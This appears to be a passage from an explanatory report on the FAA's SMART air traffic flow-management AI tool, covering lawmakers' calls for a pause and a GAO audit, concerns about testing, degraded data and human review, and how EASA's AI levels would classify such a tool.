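Four days later, most of the Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that they wanted the GAO to examine the FAA's safety risk management for SMART and related systems, identify the measures the FAA uses to judge performance, and assess how the FAA developed and deployed SMART. They were concerned that SMART might interfere with controllers'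 decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information".

"Hallucinate" usually describes a language model making something up. Neither the FAA nor ASI has disclosed whether SMART contains a language model, and published descriptions of it mostly cover forecasting. A forecasting model can still predict a precise but badly wrong number of aircraft for a sector, which would mislead a traffic manager just as much.

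On November 24, two weeks after the national expansion, 24 House Democrats led by Rick Larsen, the transportation committee's senior Democrat, criticized the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system" in a letter. They said they still hadn't received substantive information proving that the FAA had properly validated it. They asked what data the FAA had used to validate SMART, what would keep air traffic control reliable if the tool failed, and whether managers had retaliated against employees who raised concerns. They gave the agency until November 30 to reply.

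*US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly. Neither an FAA reply nor a GAO decision on the audit appears to have become public by early December, though the FAA may have replied privately. An audit would take months, so it couldn't have informed the November expansion even if GAO had accepted the request immediately.

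### The 90-day evaluation

The October 9 letter's signers understood that the FAA would evaluate SMART for 90 days before using it nationwide. Ninety days from the launch would have been December 20, but the FAA expanded SMART nationwide after 50 days. It had already added three other regions in October.

The FAA may not have promised to wait that long. In *Ocasio-Cortez, McClain Delaney, Beyer, Mfume, Subramanyam, and Elfreth Lead Calls to Pause* (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, another leader of the letter, described a plan to expand nationwide within the 90 days. The November date fits that plan. The two versions could also describe a single plan in which the evaluation continued while SMART expanded. In that case, the FAA would have needed some other test for deciding when SMART was ready for more airspace, and the lawmakers had asked what that test was.

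The length of the evaluation may matter less than the weather during it. Late September to early November misses the height of the summer thunderstorm season and most of winter. If the conditions most likely to cause errors occurred on one day in 20, a 50-day evaluation would include two or three such days on average, and a 90-day evaluation four or five. Neither would give much confidence, so the FAA would also need to run SMART on recorded data from days with such conditions in previous years. ASI could do this without affecting live traffic, and may already have done so.

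### What the lawmakers want to know

#### Bad weather and degraded data

The lawmakers asked how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data and during system outages. If each of SMART's 200 data streams were available 99.9 percent of the time and failed independently, at least one would still be missing about 18 percent of the time. Many of those gaps would be harmless, but the software has to handle each of them sensibly. For example, if a center's staffing data is missing and SMART assumes the usual number of controllers, it could recommend sending extra traffic to an understaffed center.

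Late data can be worse than missing data because it looks normal. If storms are moving at 30 knots and the weather feed is 20 minutes behind, every storm will be 10 nautical miles from where the software shows it. A test could delay the feed and check whether SMART warns its users, stops recommending routes near the storms or makes no change.

During the November 13 outage, radar data was inconsistent at 17 centers for part of the afternoon, and SMART was in use at all of them. SMART played no part in causing the outage, but the FAA could treat the outage as an unplanned test of the tool by checking what it predicted during those minutes and whether it flagged a problem.

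The lawmakers also mentioned recent cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, but the example in their letter concerns Anthropic's Mythos, a general-purpose model, and has little bearing on a flow planning tool. Tampering with the data that SMART receives is a more relevant risk. FedScoop reported that the Department of Transportation's inspector general had found the FAA failing to implement baseline security controls on its high-impact systems. "High-impact" is a cybersecurity category here, unrelated to the category in M-25-21. The audit covered 45 systems and ended in January 2026, before the FAA had chosen a supplier for SMART, but some of those systems may now supply its data.

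#### Training

The October 9 signers said several sources had told them that "frontline aviation safety workers" learned of the rollout only days in advance or not at all. They cited Parasuraman and Manzey's review of automation bias and argued that overworked staff are especially likely to rely too much on the software.

How serious this is depends on which workers they meant. A sector controller sees a SMART reroute as an ordinary change to a flight plan and may need little more than a briefing. The specialists at the SMART center and the traffic managers who accept or refuse recommendations need to know which factors the software uses, how old its data is and when its forecasts tend to be wrong. They would also benefit from practice with deliberately bad recommendations, and a few days' notice wouldn't leave time for that.

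#### Overrides and records

The lawmakers asked how much weight staff should give SMART's recommendations and whether staff can override one after their facility's leaders have accepted it. Under existing rules, a controller can always turn an aircraft off a SMART route to avoid a conflict. It is less clear what happens when a traffic manager thinks an accepted route is a mistake but no aircraft is in immediate danger.

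They also asked whether the FAA records overrides in the National Traffic Management Log or a similar system. Busy staff already leave some restrictions out of that log, so its record of overrides might be least complete during storms. SMART could automatically save each recommendation and the response to it, and staff would then only add a short reason when they refuse one.

The FAA would need to record accepted recommendations as well as refusals, along with the predicted and actual traffic in each sector, to check how often reviewers accepted bad ones. These records would also help it assign responsibility after an incident, because they would show whether the forecast was wrong, a reviewer missed a warning, or conditions changed after everyone had made a reasonable decision.

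#### Consulting the union and the airports

In the October 9 letter, the signers ask whether and when the FAA met its obligations to notify and consult the unions representing affected employees. They also ask what the agency learned from the controllers' union, the airlines and the two authorities that run the Washington-area airports. The signers don't say that the controllers' union opposed SMART or had asked for a pause, so the letter isn't evidence of the union's position.

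Consultation is useful whether or not the law requires it. Controllers know which routes look clear on a map but cross a busy stream of descending aircraft, and traffic managers know how many recommendations they can review in an hour. The FAA could have learned both before the launch from a few days of simulation with staff from the Washington center.

#### Independent oversight

The lawmakers asked who would conduct the evaluation, what would count as success, and who would oversee the tool independently. Independent oversight is awkward because the FAA both runs air traffic control and regulates aviation safety. The office that checks the safety of the air traffic organization is also part of the FAA. The National Transportation Safety Board is independent of the FAA, but it mostly investigates after something has gone wrong.

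That leaves GAO as the outside body most likely to review SMART before an accident. It can examine the FAA's records and interview its staff, but it can't order the agency to stop using SMART. The House Democrats who requested the audit were in the minority, so they couldn't force the FAA to hand over documents. Every signer named in reports on these letters is a Democrat, which may affect how the administration treats the requests, but an aviation safety specialist of any party would ask most of the same questions.

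#### Alleged retaliation

The November letter cites reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who objected to the pace of the rollout. The allegation is unproven, since *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) and The Jerusalem Post both mention it without giving details of any case, and the FAA didn't address it publicly.

It would be serious if true, because the FAA depends on staff to report problems that its data doesn't capture. If controllers and traffic managers think criticizing SMART will hurt their careers, few problems could show up in the evaluation because people kept quiet about them.

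### The reply from the FAA and the company

The FAA and ASI say that SMART is a planning aid and has no direct effect on aircraft. The tool isn't connected to the systems that controllers use to track and direct aircraft. The FAA said at the launch that staff review every recommendation, and the Department of Transportation repeated in October that FAA personnel decide whether to act on each one (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, who has called SMART essentially "dumb AI", said at a launch event, "It's always going to be a human that manages the airspace in America".

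Bedford has also made a positive case for it, telling Reuters that the agency will "make much better decisions if we have better decision-making tools" (The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*). ASI's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, spoke to NPR about public anxiety over the software (Rose (2026), *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*). The company had made the argument about human control in May, before it won the contract.

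These are strong answers to the worst fears about AI in air traffic control. SMART can't send an instruction to a pilot, move an aircraft into another's path or change a flight plan by itself. If it goes down, traffic managers can use the same programs and reroutes as before. Working without SMART also carries a risk of error, since traffic managers have long made these decisions by comparing separate screens and imperfect forecasts.

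The reply apparently partly persuaded Beyer, one of the tool's first critics. Beyer had "a good conversation" with Bedford that eased some of the congressman's worries, according to Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, published on October 2. A week later Beyer co-led the letter asking for a pause. In a statement at the time, he said he wanted the FAA to show, through controller feedback and "independently verified testing", that SMART was safe and reliable.

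The FAA's own results weaken the case against a pause. SMART had saved a reported 30 hours of flight time in its first 50 days, or 36 minutes a day across all flights, so airlines would have lost little by waiting a few more weeks. A pause was also less urgent, because a tool that changes three or four routes a day can't overload many sectors. Both points weaken as the FAA uses SMART more, so the best time to finish the testing was while it was still changing few routes.

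### Does human review answer the objections?

Human review is a good safeguard against software acting by itself but a weaker one against bad forecasts, because the reviewers may have no better information than the software uses.

Suppose SMART makes 60 recommendations a day, 3 percent of them are seriously wrong on an ordinary day, and reviewers catch 80 percent of those. Suppose also that on one day in 20, a storm or a data fault raises the share that are seriously wrong to 20 percent, and reviewers catch only 40 percent of them because they are busy and are looking at the same faulty data.

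| | Ordinary day | Bad day |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 60 | 60 |
| Seriously wrong | 1.8 | 12 |
| Caught by reviewers | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| Accepted by mistake | 0.4 | 7.2 |

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, staff accept 20 times as many bad recommendations on a bad day, and about half of all the mistakes happen on 5 percent of the days. An average over the whole period would hide this, because the FAA could truthfully report that 96 percent of recommendations were sound. The lawmakers' question about severe weather and degraded data concerns this possibility, and a statement that people review everything doesn't answer it.

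Review also can't make up for missing training or time. A traffic manager who doesn't know that SMART fills gaps in its staffing data won't think to phone the center and ask. One who has three minutes for each route may check that it avoids the storm but not look at the sectors beyond it. In both cases the FAA's description of the process is accurate because a person has reviewed the recommendation, even though the review was incomplete.

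The lack of a connection to the control systems is more reassuring, because staff have to enter each route themselves and the software couldn't misdirect hundreds of flights in a few seconds. But manual entry doesn't help with a mistake that staff can't recognize. Once they enter a bad route, it reaches the controller through the normal flight data and looks the same as a good one.

The FAA could answer most of the objections by publishing information it should already have: the safety risk management document, the results of tests on past storms and delayed data, and counts of the seriously flawed recommendations that reviewers caught and those they missed. Good results would be much better evidence for SMART than repeated assurances about who is in charge. If the FAA never collected this information, the critics' objections are reasonable even if nothing has gone wrong so far.

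### How Europe would classify a tool like SMART

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken a different approach, setting out in advance what evidence it wants for each kind of AI. In guidance published in 2024, it divided AI systems into three levels according to how much people leave to them. The examples below are illustrative:

| Level | What the AI does | Example in flow management |
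|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a person take in and understand information | A forecast of how many aircraft will enter a sector |
| 1B | Helps a person choose what to do | A recommended reroute that a traffic manager can refuse |
| 2A | Carries out tasks under a person's direction | Software that builds and sends reroutes on a manager's instruction |
| 2B | Works toward a shared goal with a person, adjusting the division of work | Software that negotiates a plan with the manager and handles part of it |
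| 3A and 3B | Decides and acts with limited human supervision, or none | Software that reroutes flights by itself |

As the FAA describes it, SMART would probably be at EASA's Level 1B. EASA expects less evidence for the lower levels, but it doesn't exempt a system because a person makes the final decision. Developers have to define the conditions in which the system should work, show that the training data covers them, and test the trained model on data it hasn't seen. They also have to detect when the system is operating outside those conditions and keep monitoring it once it's in service. For SMART, that would mean stating before launch how old the data from a weather feed could be, and what the software would do if the data was older.

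The requirements for human oversight also call for users to get enough explanation, at the right time, to judge whether to rely on the output, rather than just having someone approve each recommendation. The MAHALO experiments suggest that such explanation is hard to provide.

EASA's guidance isn't binding. In November 2025 the agency published its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in aviation, covering Levels 1 and 2, and took comments until February 2026. It planned a second proposal to apply the general requirements to specific areas of aviation, including air traffic management. The EU's AI Act leaves most rules on AI in aviation to aviation law, so EASA's work will largely determine what European providers have to do.

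Existing European rules apply to software whether or not it uses AI. A provider of air traffic services must assess the safety of a change to its systems and notify its regulator, which can choose to review the change before the provider uses it. EASA is the regulator for EUROCONTROL's Network Manager. Having a separate regulator avoids the FAA's problem of overseeing itself, but it doesn't guarantee closer review. Britain's regulator was separate from NATS but never audited the software rewrite behind the 2023 flight plan failure.

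EASA's levels also depend on a system's role on paper, which is a weakness for tools like SMART because their role in practice can change without any change to the software. A tool may start at Level 1B, with traffic managers checking each route carefully. After a year of mostly good advice and continuing staff shortages, they may accept nearly everything within a few seconds. The software is then making most of the decisions, but its classification and supporting evidence are still based on people making them. A regulator could require operators to report how long reviews take and how often staff detect planted errors, and could reclassify the tool if the checks have become a formality.
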